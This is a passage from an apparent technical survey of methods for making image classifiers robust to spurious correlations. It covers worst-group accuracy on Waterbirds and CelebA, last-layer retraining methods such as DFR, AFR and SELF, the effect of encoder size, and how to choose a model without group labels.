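| 21 million | 72.7% | 90.4% | 17.7 |
| 86 million | 84.0% | 94.0% | 10.0 |
| 300 million | 89.3% | 97.1% | 7.8 |
| 1.1 billion | 92.8% | 96.4% | 3.6 |

With the largest encoder, a method that does nothing about spurious correlations has a higher WGA than the 91.4% that Rammohan and colleagues list for Group DRO with a ResNet-50. The benefit of group labels shrinks with each increase in encoder size. Waterbirds results from a large encoder should therefore be reported with the WGA of an ordinary classifier on the same encoder. Otherwise, readers may credit the method with gains that came from the encoder.

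Larger encoders help less on other datasets. Spawrious contains images of dog breeds in different locations. On its hardest version, the ordinary classifier's WGA rose from 25.0% with the smallest encoder to 52.4% with the largest, compared with 73.9% for deep feature reweighting. In a version of MetaShift where all cats are indoors and all dogs outdoors in training, and the reverse in testing, WGA was 79.2% with the 300-million-parameter encoder and 76.8% with the largest. Waterbirds may be easier because these encoders have learned a great deal about birds from other photographs.

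Rammohan and colleagues also found that smaller self-supervised encoders are better at locating the main object. In DINOv3, a later family, the smallest encoder directed 76.7% of its attention to the area around the bird, compared with 57.7% for one with 6.7 billion parameters. Their method, A², therefore uses a small encoder to choose two square crops and the largest DINOv2 encoder to encode them. A² keeps only the regions that receive the most attention, whereas MaskTune hides the region that a network relied on. A² raised WGA on Waterbirds from 92.8% to 95.3%, but cropping the centre of every image gave 94.9%, because the birds are usually in the middle.

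Cropping works when the class depends on the main object and the spurious attribute lies elsewhere in the image. In CelebA, however, gender and hair colour belong to the same person, and Rammohan and colleagues say the default attention fails on this dataset. Large-scale pretraining does help on CelebA when the classifier is trained on balanced data. Hamidieh and colleagues reached a WGA of 87.2% this way, both with CLIP and with a SimCLR encoder trained on ImageNet.

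CLIP learns from captions as well as images, so it isn't self-supervised in the sense used here. It can classify an image without training on the benchmark by comparing the image with short descriptions of each class. This *zero-shot* classification can't pick up the correlation in the Waterbirds training set, yet Rammohan and colleagues found a WGA of only 46.9% with OpenCLIP, an open version of the model. A linear classifier fitted on the skewed training data reached 69.2%. The zero-shot association between birds and backgrounds must therefore come from the pretraining or from the descriptions, and the word "waterbird" contains "water".

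*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reduces this association by splitting CLIP's features into 50 concepts and removing those that match text descriptions of the background. Zero-shot WGA on Waterbirds improved by 22.6%. This requires no group labels, but someone must know that the background is the problem and describe it in words.

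## Retraining only the last layer

A classifier may fail on waterbirds in a forest because its encoder doesn't represent the bird well enough for any last layer to recognize it. It may also fail because its last layer gives too much weight to the forest, even though the encoder represents the bird well. Both problems cause the same mistakes, so we can't distinguish them by WGA alone, but only the first requires a different encoder.

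Suppose an encoder has a feature c, which is +1 for waterbirds and −1 for landbirds, and a feature a, which is +1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land backgrounds. A last layer that computes c + 2a gives a waterbird on land a score of −1 and misclassifies it as a landbird. Changing the weights to 2c + a corrects this error without changing the encoder. If the encoder provides only the background feature a, no last layer can correct it.

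### What ERM encoders learn about the bird

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, removed image backgrounds to test whether networks had learned the core feature. They trained networks with ERM on several versions of Waterbirds, starting from an encoder pretrained on ImageNet, and tested them on ordinary images and on the same birds against a plain grey background. On the grey images, WGA is the lower of the accuracies on the two bird types.

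| Training images | WGA, ordinary images | WGA, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background fits the class in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background fits the class in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background fits the class in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background recognized birds on grey almost as well as a network trained only on grey images. The network trained on grey images (last row) can't have learned the correlation between bird and background, yet its WGA on ordinary images was hardly better than that of ordinary ERM. This complicates the usual account of Waterbirds, because some of ERM's mistakes may come from cluttered backgrounds in general rather than from this correlation.

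Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, making the background the class and the bird the spurious attribute. With a 95% correlation, WGA was 77.4% on ordinary images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. Birds therefore mislead a background classifier almost as much as backgrounds mislead a bird classifier. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the background is a much simpler feature than the bird, at least for a network that has learned about objects from ImageNet.

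The score for a whole image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to process the bird and the background almost independently and add their contributions in the last layer, which is why retraining only that layer can work.

Retraining the last layer does not always require a pretrained network. Shah and colleagues had used stacked images to show that networks ignore the harder half, and Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks trained from random weights. The top half of each image showed a zero or a one, which was the spurious attribute. The bottom half showed another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle, which defined the class. They then fitted a logistic regression to the encoder's features using group-balanced data. When the top half matched the class in 95% or 99% of the encoder's training images,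 the regression predicted the class almost as accurately as a network trained on the bottom half alone.

At a 100% correlation, the networks' own WGA was zero, but the regression still recovered the digits with about 99% accuracy and did well on the clothing. A control experiment weakens the clothing result. Features from a network trained only on the zeros and ones gave 92.5% accuracy on the other digits, 92.1% on clothing and 61.4% on vehicles. For clothing and vehicles, these features worked about as well as those learned from the complete images. The core feature may therefore be easy to read from almost any image features, so accuracy after refitting can be high even if training on the task added nothing.

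### Deep feature reweighting

*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which several of the methods above use as their final step, turns this test into a training procedure:

1. Train a network with ERM on the skewed training set, then freeze the encoder Φ.
2. From the validation set, take all images of the smallest group and equally many from each of the others. Call this balanced set B.
3. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one, w, on B.
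4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times with different random images from the larger groups, and average the weights.

The new last layer minimizes

$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\ell\big(w\cdot\Phi(x_i),\,y_i\big)+\lambda\,\|w\|_1$$

The penalty ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, and it pushes the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero. The penalty matters because B is small. The smallest group in the Waterbirds validation set has 133 images, so B has 532 images for 2,048 features. Without the penalty, WGA was 87.7% instead of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 86.0% instead of 88.3% on CelebA.

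ERM had reached a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 74.9% on Waterbirds and 46.9% on CelebA, and the published figures for Group DRO were 91.4% and 88.9%. WGA fell when Kirichenko and colleagues retrained more of the network on the balanced images. Resetting and retraining the last block of layers gave 90.7% on Waterbirds and 83.0% on CelebA. Retraining every layer gave 35.6% and 77.8%, because a few hundred images are too few to train a whole network.

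It is tempting to conclude that ERM learns the core feature in spite of the spurious correlation. For CelebA this is right, but for Waterbirds most of the credit belongs to ImageNet:

| How the encoder was trained | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DFR | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, then the benchmark | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The benchmark only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
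| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

An encoder never trained on Waterbirds came within about four points of the full procedure. An encoder trained only on Waterbirds was barely better than guessing, even with a retrained last layer, because 4,795 images are not enough to learn what distinguishes the two kinds of bird. CelebA has 34 times as many images, and an encoder trained only on CelebA learned hair colour well, although its original last layer misclassified most blond men.

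The encoder doesn't need to be trained on minority images either. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from the first-stage training data, ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Refitting the last layer on balanced training images, including the withheld minority images, raised it to 89.9% and 89.0%.

### Refitting without group labels

DFR needs group labels for the images on which it fits the last layer. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, tested how well retraining works when the held-out images are balanced only by class. On Waterbirds, class-balanced retraining did as well as DFR, with a WGA of 92.6% compared with 92.4%. The two methods are practically the same on this dataset because the validation set has balanced backgrounds within each class,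 so drawing both classes equally often also draws all four groups equally often.

CelebA is a real test of class balancing because its validation set is as skewed as its training set. Blond men make up 3% of a class-balanced sample, compared with 25% of the group-balanced sample used by DFR. Worst-group accuracy was 73.7% with class balancing and 87.0% with DFR.

*Automatic feature reweighting* (AFR) tries to close this gap with the errors of the first network. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, set aside a random 20% of the training images, train with ERM on the rest until the network fits them, and then refit the last layer on the images set aside. Image i has the weight

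$$\mu_i=\frac{\beta_{y_i}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_i)}{\sum_j\beta_{y_j}\exp(-\gamma\,\hat p_j)}$$

where p̂_i is the ERM network's probability for the correct class, β_y is one divided by the number of held-out images in class y, and γ sets how strongly low confidence counts. A second term in the loss keeps the new last layer close to the old one.

With γ = 4.4, if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land, the exponential is 0.015 for the bird on water and 0.64 for the bird on land, so the bird on land counts 42 times as much. No image can count more than about 81 times as much as another of its class, which is the ratio of the exponential at probability 0 to its value at probability 1. With this γ, each of the four groups in Waterbirds received between 15% and 31% of the total weight, although their shares of the data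 range from 1% to 73%.

Like XRM, AFR evaluates each image with a network that did not train on it, which avoids the problem of memorized images. AFR adds 6% to the training time of ERM on average, compared with 205% for Just Train Twice and 550% for Correct-n-Contrast.

AFR reached a WGA of 90.4% on Waterbirds. This is more impressive than the score of class-balanced retraining, because AFR's held-out images come from the skewed training set and should include only about 11 waterbirds on land. Qiu and colleagues chose γ and the other settings using group labels on validation images, but AFR achieved nearly all of its gain on Waterbirds with only five labelled images. DFR overfitted the same five and did worse than ERM. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend using any available group labels for fitting rather than only for tuning. That advice seems to hold when labels are plentiful, as on CelebA,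 where DFR eventually overtook AFR.

On CelebA, AFR reached only 82.0%. The training set has 16.5 times as many blond women as blond men, so balancing the two groups would require giving blond men 16.5 times the average weight of blond women. At ERM's test error rates for the two groups, even a rule that counted only misclassified images would give the men just 4.8 times the average weight. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find the weights that would best balance the groups, given each image's class and the ERM predictions. It failed too, which confirmed that the problem is not specific to their formula. With true group labels, the same held-out images and encoder gave a WGA of about 86%, so the limitation was in the weights rather than in the information the encoder had captured.

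*Selective last-layer finetuning* (SELF), also by LaBonte and colleagues, chooses a few held-out images instead of weighting all of them. Its best version compares the fully trained ERM network with a copy saved early in training and keeps the images on which their predictions differ. If the early copy relies on the background and the final network has learned more about the bird, their predictions should differ mostly on images where the two cues conflict. SELF then finetunes the existing last layer on the selected images.

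Because disagreement doesn't depend on the label, only the selected images need labels. These make up less than 3% of the held-out set, and in some cases there are as few as 20. It also means that a landbird mislabeled "waterbird" isn't selected just for having the wrong label, as it would be by a method that looks for errors. SELF reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.0% on Waterbirds and 83.9% on CelebA, using group labels only to choose settings.

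| Method | Images for the last layer | Group labels in fitting | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | – | No | 81.9% | 67.2% |
| Class-balanced retraining | Half the validation set | No | 92.6% | 73.7% |
| SELF | Selected from half the validation set | No | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| AFR | 20% of the training set | No | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| DFR | Half the validation set | Yes | 92.4% | 87.0% |

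(The row for AFR comes from Qiu and colleagues, the others from LaBonte and colleagues.)

LaBonte and colleagues split the training set at random, trained a model with ERM on one part and refitted its last layer on a class-balanced sample of the other. This improved worst-group accuracy by up to 17 points over class-balanced ERM on all the images, with no extra data or labels. They called the gain, which had no explanation, a "free lunch" because both parts have the same shortage of minority images.

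### Neural collapse or group balance

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, set out to explain the free lunch and began with a hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. It started from *neural collapse*, a phenomenon in which long training draws the features of all training images in a class towards a single point, the class mean. The argument ran as follows:

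1. During ERM, the features collapse to class means. Majority images dominate these means, so the last layer becomes biased.
2. Features of held-out images do not collapse, because the network never trained on them.
3. A last layer fitted on held-out images by gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.
4. Under some conditions, the widest-margin boundary is also the best one for the worst group.

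To test the first step, Hill and colleagues measured how much features vary within classes compared with between them:

$$\mathcal{NC}_1=\frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_{\text{within}}\,\Sigma_{\text{between}}^{\dagger}\big)$$

Here C is the number of classes, the two Σ are covariance matrices, and † marks a generalized inverse. Collapse means this number goes to zero. Computing it exactly for their image networks would have taken about 150 gigabytes of memory, so they estimated it with random vectors, which took about two megabytes.

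The number did not approach zero on any of four datasets, even after more than three times the usual training. It was also similar on training and held-out images, which contradicts the explanation in the second step. The later steps were not well supported either. After ten times the usual training, the last layer was still far from the widest-margin solution. A group's smallest margin on held-out images also did not predict its test accuracy well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.29 on Waterbirds and 0.46 to 0.53 on CelebA.

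Their second, simpler hypothesis was that refitting helps when the held-out images have a better balance of groups than the images used for ERM. They tested it by controlling the *group ratio*, the number of minority images divided by the number of majority images within each class. They set this ratio to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1.0, separately for the ERM stage and for the last layer, while keeping the amount of data constant and the classes equal. ERM without refitting received the held-out images as additional training data, so both procedures used the same number of images.

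Refitting clearly improved WGA only when the held-out images had the higher ratio, and it lowered WGA when they had the lower one. When the ratios were equal, the two procedures had similar results. The same pattern appeared with a Swin Transformer, which has a different architecture.

Hill and colleagues also report correlations between the WGA of ERM and the WGA after refitting. Averaged over the five held-out ratios, these were 0.93 on Waterbirds and above 0.99 on CivilComments (online comments in which toxicity correlates with mentions of identity groups). They were weaker on MultiNLI (sentence pairs), at about 0.80, and on CelebA, at about 0.74. Each coefficient is for a single held-out ratio, so presumably the ratio in the ERM data varied. If so, the high values mean that the balance of the encoder's training data still affected WGA after refitting. The evidence for the hypothesis itself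 comes from comparing different held-out ratios.

On this account, the free lunch in the earlier work came from comparison with a weak baseline. When neither stage balanced the classes, refitting on equally skewed data was no better than ERM on any of the four datasets. LaBonte and colleagues had balanced the classes by drawing examples of the rarer class more often, which makes WGA deteriorate during ERM training on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer on fixed features doesn't have that problem, so it recovered the WGA that ERM reaches with a better balancing method. This part of the gain comes from more stable training rather than better group balance.

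Class-balanced retraining and AFR fit the hypothesis more directly because both change the effective group proportions of the held-out data. Class-balanced retraining does this by balancing the classes, and AFR also weights examples according to the model's errors. Hill and colleagues conclude that DFR, which balances the groups exactly, probably sets the upper limit on how well refitting methods can perform without group labels. The limit is not strict, since equal group proportions were not the best on MultiNLI.

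### Different encoders, similar results

If refitting corrects most of what ERM does wrong, it should also reduce the differences between methods that train the encoder in different ways. ProME, the method of Wang and colleagues, provides a test because it changes both parts of the network. Its first stage infers two environments from the distance between each image and the average of its class. With μ_y for the mean feature vector of the image's own class, μ_y′ for that of the other class, and both scaled to length one, the *prototype margin* is

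$$s_i=\cos\big(\Phi(x_i),\mu_{y_i}\big)-\cos\big(\Phi(x_i),\mu_{y_i'}\big)$$

A waterbird on land with a similarity of 0.55 to the average waterbird and 0.70 to the average landbird has a margin of −0.15. After a short period of ordinary training, ProME puts the half of the images with the lowest margins in one environment and the rest in the other. It then continues training with the invariant risk minimization penalty and a second penalty on the difference in loss between the environments.

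The classifier in this stage uses the same two similarities, so a low margin means a high loss. Like Just Train Twice, ProME therefore assumes that minority examples tend to have high loss, but it splits the data at the median margin instead of singling out misclassified examples. The low-margin half of Waterbirds has about 2,400 training images, of which at most 240 can be minority examples. The accuracy that Wang and colleagues report for the split implies that roughly 96% of the minority examples fall in this half, but they make up only about a tenth of it.

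The second stage freezes several versions of the encoder saved during training, refits the last layer of each on the validation images with all groups weighted equally, and keeps the version with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation. ProME reached 93.1% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA. Because it uses validation group labels for fitting, the fair comparison is with DFR, which reached 92.9% and 88.3%.

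To see what the first stage contributes, Wang and colleagues changed one part of it at a time on Waterbirds:

| First stage | WGA before refitting | WGA after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by margin, as in ProME | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Split by loss | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Split by margin, no penalties | 73.0% | 90.7% |
| Split by the margins of a separate, frozen encoder | 69.0% | 90.6% |

The four variants differ by up to 12.2 points before refitting and by up to 1.25 points afterwards, which is within the variation between runs. The penalties improved the first-stage classifier by about six points but did not measurably improve the final one. On CelebA, the gain seems to come from choosing among several encoders. Refitting a single saved encoder gave 86.9%, while refitting several and then choosing among them gave 89.3% to 89.9%.

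Ordinary ERM networks show the same convergence. Kirichenko and colleagues trained eight such networks on Waterbirds with different settings. The networks' WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the last layer was refitted and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The network with the highest initial WGA reached 89.5%, while one that started at 73.5% reached 93.1%.

A higher WGA for the complete network is therefore weak evidence that a method has improved the encoder. Much of the gain may come from the last layer, as it did for SAGE, where retraining that layer on a balanced synthetic set produced most of the improvement on CelebA. A paper that claims better features should report WGA after the same balanced refit for its encoder and ERM's. Users without group labels can't do this refit, however, so the differences before refitting are the ones they would notice. The contrastive encoder of Zhang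 and colleagues reached 84.0% on Waterbirds with a last layer fitted on skewed data, which is useful even if ERM's encoder could do as well with group labels.

The source of the group-labelled images also matters. Wang and colleagues kept their encoder fixed and refitted the last layer on either the training or the validation images, balanced by group both times. Kirichenko and colleagues had made the same comparison with ERM encoders:

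| | Refitted on training groups | Refitted on validation groups |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, Wang and colleagues | 73.8% | 92.5% |
| Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues | 90.2% | 92.9% |
| CelebA, Wang and colleagues | 87.6% | 89.4% |
| CelebA, Kirichenko and colleagues | 80.7% | 88.3% |

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to the size of the smallest training group, which has 56 images in Waterbirds and 1,387 in CelebA. But CelebA has the larger gap in the other pair of results, so group size can't be the whole explanation.

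Memorization may explain the difference on CelebA. An encoder that has memorized its training images gives the rare ones features that already fit their labels, so a new last layer has little to correct. Kirichenko and colleagues trained for 50 passes through CelebA, compared with about seven for Wang and colleagues. Consistent with this explanation, when the encoder was trained without the blond men, refitting on training images gave a WGA of 89.0% rather than 80.7%. On Waterbirds, the difference may come from how the two teams fitted the last layer. Kirichenko and colleagues averaged over several balanced subsets, used a penalty that removes features and tuned the class weights, all of which should help when a group has only 56 images.

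### When the encoder is the limit

The four variants of ProME's first stage all started from the same ImageNet encoder, which already represented birds well. Hamidieh and colleagues instead trained self-supervised encoders from random weights. Even with a group-balanced last layer, WGA on Waterbirds was only 48.3%. LateTVG, which changes how the encoder learns, raised WGA to 51.9%, averaged over its five best settings. An encoder pretrained on ImageNet reached 79.3% with the same kind of last layer. The first explanation applies to the encoders trained from random weights, because they barely represent the bird.

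The missing class labels probably don't explain the low accuracy on Waterbirds, since the supervised encoder that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds alone reached only 53.9% after DFR. The small dataset is the common factor. On CelebA, which has enough images, LateTVG gained about four points over the ordinary self-supervised encoder. Both had a balanced last layer, so this improvement must come from the encoder.

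Large pretrained networks can also reach this limit. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a ResNet-50 classified by shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained its last layer on images whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings, which raised the figure to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images gave 81.4%. The existing features contained some shape information that the last layer could use, but most of the increase required different features.

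Sometimes the encoder computes the core feature but discards it towards the last layer, as Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*. They fit the new classifier on features selected from all layers and report significant gains in WGA on several benchmarks. So even if an ordinary refit of the last layer gives a poor result, an earlier layer may still contain the core feature.

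## Choosing a model without group labels

All the methods above have settings to choose, such as the penalty on large weights, the factor for upweighting errors and the epoch at which to stop. The usual procedure is to train several candidates and keep the one that does best on a validation set. Picking the one with the highest WGA requires group labels for the validation images, so a method that trains without group labels can still depend on them.

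Liu and colleagues measured this dependence by tuning three methods twice, once for WGA on the validation set and once for average accuracy. CVaR DRO in the table is the older approach that minimizes the loss on whichever images currently have the highest loss. The WGAs on the test set were:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for WGA | Waterbirds, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for WGA | CelebA, tuned for average |
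|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9% | 62.0% | 64.4% | 36.1% |

ERM tuned for worst-group accuracy reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA, so all three methods did worse than this ERM baseline when they were tuned without validation group labels. JTT's 40.6% on CelebA is almost the same as the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues found for ERM with standard settings.

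(Both Arefin and colleagues and Luo and colleagues list the 40.6% and 24.4% beside average accuracies of 88.0% and 85.1%. Those averages are identical to the ones for the runs tuned for WGA, so they probably belong to different models.)

### Why average accuracy favours the uncorrected model

Only 182 of the 19,867 images in the CelebA validation set show blond men. ERM classifies about 47% of blond men correctly, and classifying the rest correctly would raise average accuracy by only half a percentage point. JTT tuned for worst-group accuracy has an average accuracy of 88.0%, compared with 95.6% for ERM. Tuning JTT for average accuracy will therefore favour settings that make it behave like ERM.

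With an upweighting factor of 1, JTT is identical to ERM. With a weak penalty and long training, the network can memorize the upweighted images instead of learning the core feature from them. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy typically led to weaker penalties and more epochs. When they tuned for worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the best penalty for JTT was 10,000 times as strong as the best for ERM.

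*Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with choosing when to stop training. During one stretch of a network's training on Waterbirds, accuracy on minority validation images kept rising while accuracy on majority images fell for many epochs before recovering. Average accuracy fell too, since most images belong to the majority. A rule that keeps the network with the best average accuracy could therefore discard later versions of the network just as they begin to rely less on the background.

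They measure the damage by a ratio that they call the *price of unawareness*:

$$\mathrm{PoU}=\frac{\max_{\gamma}\mathrm{WGA}(\gamma)}{\mathrm{WGA}(\hat\gamma)}$$

Here γ ranges over the candidate settings, and γ̂ is the candidate with the highest average accuracy on the validation set. A ratio of 1 means that the lack of group labels causes no loss in performance. On Waterbirds the ratio was 1.36 for JTT, 1.32 for LfF and 1.53 for MaskTune, compared with 1.03 for ERM. On CelebA it was 1.25 for JTT and 1.68 for LfF.

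These figures probably understate how much worst-group accuracy is lost by choosing without group labels, because the ratio covers only the candidates that were tried. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose the step size and weight penalty by ERM's average accuracy, then reused them for every other method. JTT's WGA on Waterbirds was 44.5%, so a ratio of 1.36 puts its best candidate at only about 60%. Liu and colleagues got 86.7% with a larger network, but the lack of a strong weight penalty must also explain some of the difference.

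They also averaged WGA over all candidates, which is what a user could expect from choosing at random:

| Method | Waterbirds, highest average accuracy | Waterbirds, random choice | CelebA, highest average accuracy | CelebA, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 27.2% | 34.8% | 24.5% |
| LfF | 51.1% | 51.7% | 40.0% | 45.6% |
| JTT | 44.5% | 49.6% | 37.8% | 41.1% |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 46.8% | 37.0% | 29.9% |

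For JTT and LfF, choosing a model at random was at least as good as choosing by average accuracy. For ERM, average accuracy was a useful guide because it rules out badly trained networks. It is misleading mainly when a method trades some accuracy on the majority for accuracy on the minority.

### The balanced validation set of Waterbirds

On Waterbirds, even choosing a model by average validation accuracy can depend on group labels indirectly. The validation set has 467 landbirds on land, 466 landbirds on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The images were sorted by group to build this set, so users benefit from the group labels even if they don't use them directly.

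Suppose one classifier is right on 99% of the images with the usual background and 70% of the others, while a second is right on 93% and 90%. At the training proportions, their average accuracies are 97.6% and 92.9%, so the first would be selected. On the balanced validation set, the averages are 84.5% and 91.5%, so the second would be selected. Plain average accuracy on the Waterbirds validation set is therefore a better guide to worst-group accuracy than it would be if that set were drawn from the same source as the training data.

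Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues prevent this leak by weighting each image by its group's proportion in the training data. The weighting needs group labels, but uses them only to remove information that a user would not normally have.

JTT's drop to 62.5% on Waterbirds may not contradict the idea of a leak, because the average accuracies that Liu and colleagues report must be weighted too. Their ERM accuracies for the four groups average 97.3% at the training proportions, which is the figure they list, but only about 86% on the balanced test set. If they used the same weighted average for tuning, the balance did not help JTT.

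Arefin and colleagues compare these criteria more directly. They trained CoBalT, which balances clusters of image parts, and chose when to stop by three measures: accuracy on the worst human-labelled group, average accuracy, and accuracy on the worst inferred group. Each combination of a class and a discovered concept counted as one inferred group.

| Stopping rule | WGA on Waterbirds | WGA on CelebA |
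|---|---|---|
| Worst human-labelled group | 90.6% | 88.0% |
| Worst inferred group | 89.0% | 89.2% |
| Average accuracy | 90.6% | 81.1% |

Selecting models by average validation accuracy worked as well as using human group labels on Waterbirds, where the validation set is balanced, but it lowered worst-group accuracy by seven points on CelebA, where the validation set is as skewed as the training set. Selecting with inferred groups worked about as well as with human labels on both datasets, given the variation between runs.

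This test is milder than the one for JTT because the rules only determined when to stop training, not CoBalT's other settings, such as the strength λ of its class balancing. Arefin and colleagues suggest choosing λ by the silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are and needs no labels. CoBalT also samples rare combinations more often throughout training, so stopping at the wrong epoch does not reduce it to ERM.

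### Worst-class accuracy

Class labels are always available, so a user can choose the model with the highest accuracy on its worst class. Yang and colleagues found this rule surprisingly effective in *Change is Hard*. How much it reveals about the groups depends on the make-up of each class. If a share π of the validation images in a class belongs to a minority group, and the classifier is right on a fraction w of the class, its accuracy a on the minority group satisfies

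$$a\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-w}{\pi}$$

The lower limit is reached when every error falls on the minority group. On the Waterbirds validation set π is 0.5, so a class accuracy of 90% guarantees at least 80% on each background. Among blond people in CelebA π is only 0.06, so class accuracy must exceed 94% before it guarantees anything about the men. The ERM accuracies of Liu and colleagues give about 87% on the blond class, nearly all of it from women.

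The rule can still work on CelebA because accuracy on blond men and blond women tends to rise and fall together. A classifier that predicts "blond" more often gets more of both groups right, and class imbalance accounts for much of the problem on this dataset. The rule would fail on a validation set with the training proportions of Waterbirds, where a classifier that uses only the background would still score well on both classes.

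Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues use worst-class accuracy for a different purpose. It replaces WGA in their final test on BAR, a set of photographs of human actions that has no group labels. The test photographs show each action in scenes that the training set lacks. Poor accuracy on a class can then reveal that a model relies on the scene, even without scene labels.

### Groups that the method infers

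A method that infers groups for the training images can usually infer them for the validation images too, and then select the model by its accuracy on the worst inferred group. GEORGE keeps the network with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster, as Garg and colleagues explain. XRM runs its twin networks on the validation images and groups the images by whether either twin makes a mistake. uLA groups images by their true class and the prediction of its first classifier, which it fits on a frozen self-supervised encoder. For example, if this classifier classifies a waterbird as a landbird, uLA treats the image as a waterbird on land.

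Arefin and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA for XRM. These results, like uLA's, show that the selection rules can work without human group labels. Both sets of results are only indirect evidence of how well each rule ranks candidate models, because they also depend on how the candidates were trained.

Pseudo-groups based on errors can differ greatly from the true groups. If the first classifier had ERM's error rates on CelebA, it would misclassify about 96 blond men and 313 blond women in the validation set, so the pseudo-group for blond men would be about three-quarters women. Accuracy on this pseudo-group might still rise and fall with accuracy on blond men, but it would mostly measure accuracy on the blond women the first classifier misclassified.

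Using the same signal for training and selection is also risky. On the coloured digits whose class was the colour, XRM treated the core feature as spurious and did much worse than ERM. Validation groups inferred by the same twin networks would contain the same mistake, so they would tend to favour models that had learned the wrong feature. Holding out the validation data wouldn't correct this, because the mistake would be in its inferred group labels.

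### The pseudo-group criterion of classification trees

The neural classification tree of Garg and colleagues sorts the images of each class into an easy and a hard branch, which gives four branches for two classes. Their criterion, *pseudo worst-group accuracy* (pWGA), is the lowest validation accuracy among these branches, with each image assigned to the branch that the tree predicts for it. If the tree splits again, pWGA still uses the original branches so that the pseudo-groups do not become too small.

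They use pWGA to choose settings, to stop training and to decide how deep the tree should be. For the depth, they accept a further split t only if

$$\mathrm{pWGA}^{(t)}\;\ge\;p^*-1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^*(1-p^*)}{n}}$$

where p* is the best value so far and n is the number of images in the worst pseudo-group. The subtracted term is a tolerance for chance. With 133 images at 90% accuracy, the square root is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 133) = 0.026, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a tolerance of about 5 points. A deeper tree at 86% would pass, and one at 84% would not. With 13 images, the tolerance grows to 16 points.

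Garg and colleagues call this a Wilson tolerance, but the formula is the simpler normal approximation. A perfect score makes p*(1 − p*) zero, so the formula allows no tolerance, even for a small group.

pWGA is based on accuracy within each branch. Since each branch belongs to one class, this is the share of the images sent there that really have that class. WGA is based on the share of each true group's images that the classifier gets right, so pWGA values are not estimates of WGA. On CelebA, pWGA after the first split was 70% on the validation set, while the true WGA was 86.1% on the test set. CelebA has so many non-blond people that even a low error rate can put many of them in a blond branch.

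For choosing a model, however, the ranking is what counts. Garg and colleagues compared pWGA with the true WGA on held-out data across training epochs, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put everything in the same order:

| Dataset | Rank correlation of pWGA with true WGA |
|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.92 |
| Coloured digits | 0.90 |
| Waterbirds | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.71 |
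| Handwritten digits with few eights | 0.43 |

The CelebA result is the most persuasive because the validation set there is not balanced. A second split lowered the true WGA from 86.1% to 82.0%, and the rule stopped after the first split in four of five runs. The correlation is weak on the handwritten digits because the first network already recognized many of the eights, which is also why the tree did not improve on ERM there.

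Each of these correlations is calculated across epochs of a single training run. Searching for settings means comparing different runs, where pWGA could be a better or worse guide. A high correlation over a whole run may also come largely from the early epochs, when WGA rises steeply. Choosing among several good candidates is harder than telling those early epochs from later ones.

### Removing the settings

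Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues try to avoid the choice altogether. Their method, Targeted Augmentations for Bias mitigation (TAB), replaces JTT's early stopping and upweighting factor with fixed rules:

1. Train a reference model until it fits the training set, and record the loss of every image after each epoch.
2. Within each class, split the images into two clusters by k-means, using the whole loss history as the vector.
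3. Repeat random images from the smaller cluster until both clusters have the same size.
4. Train a new network from the start on the enlarged training set.

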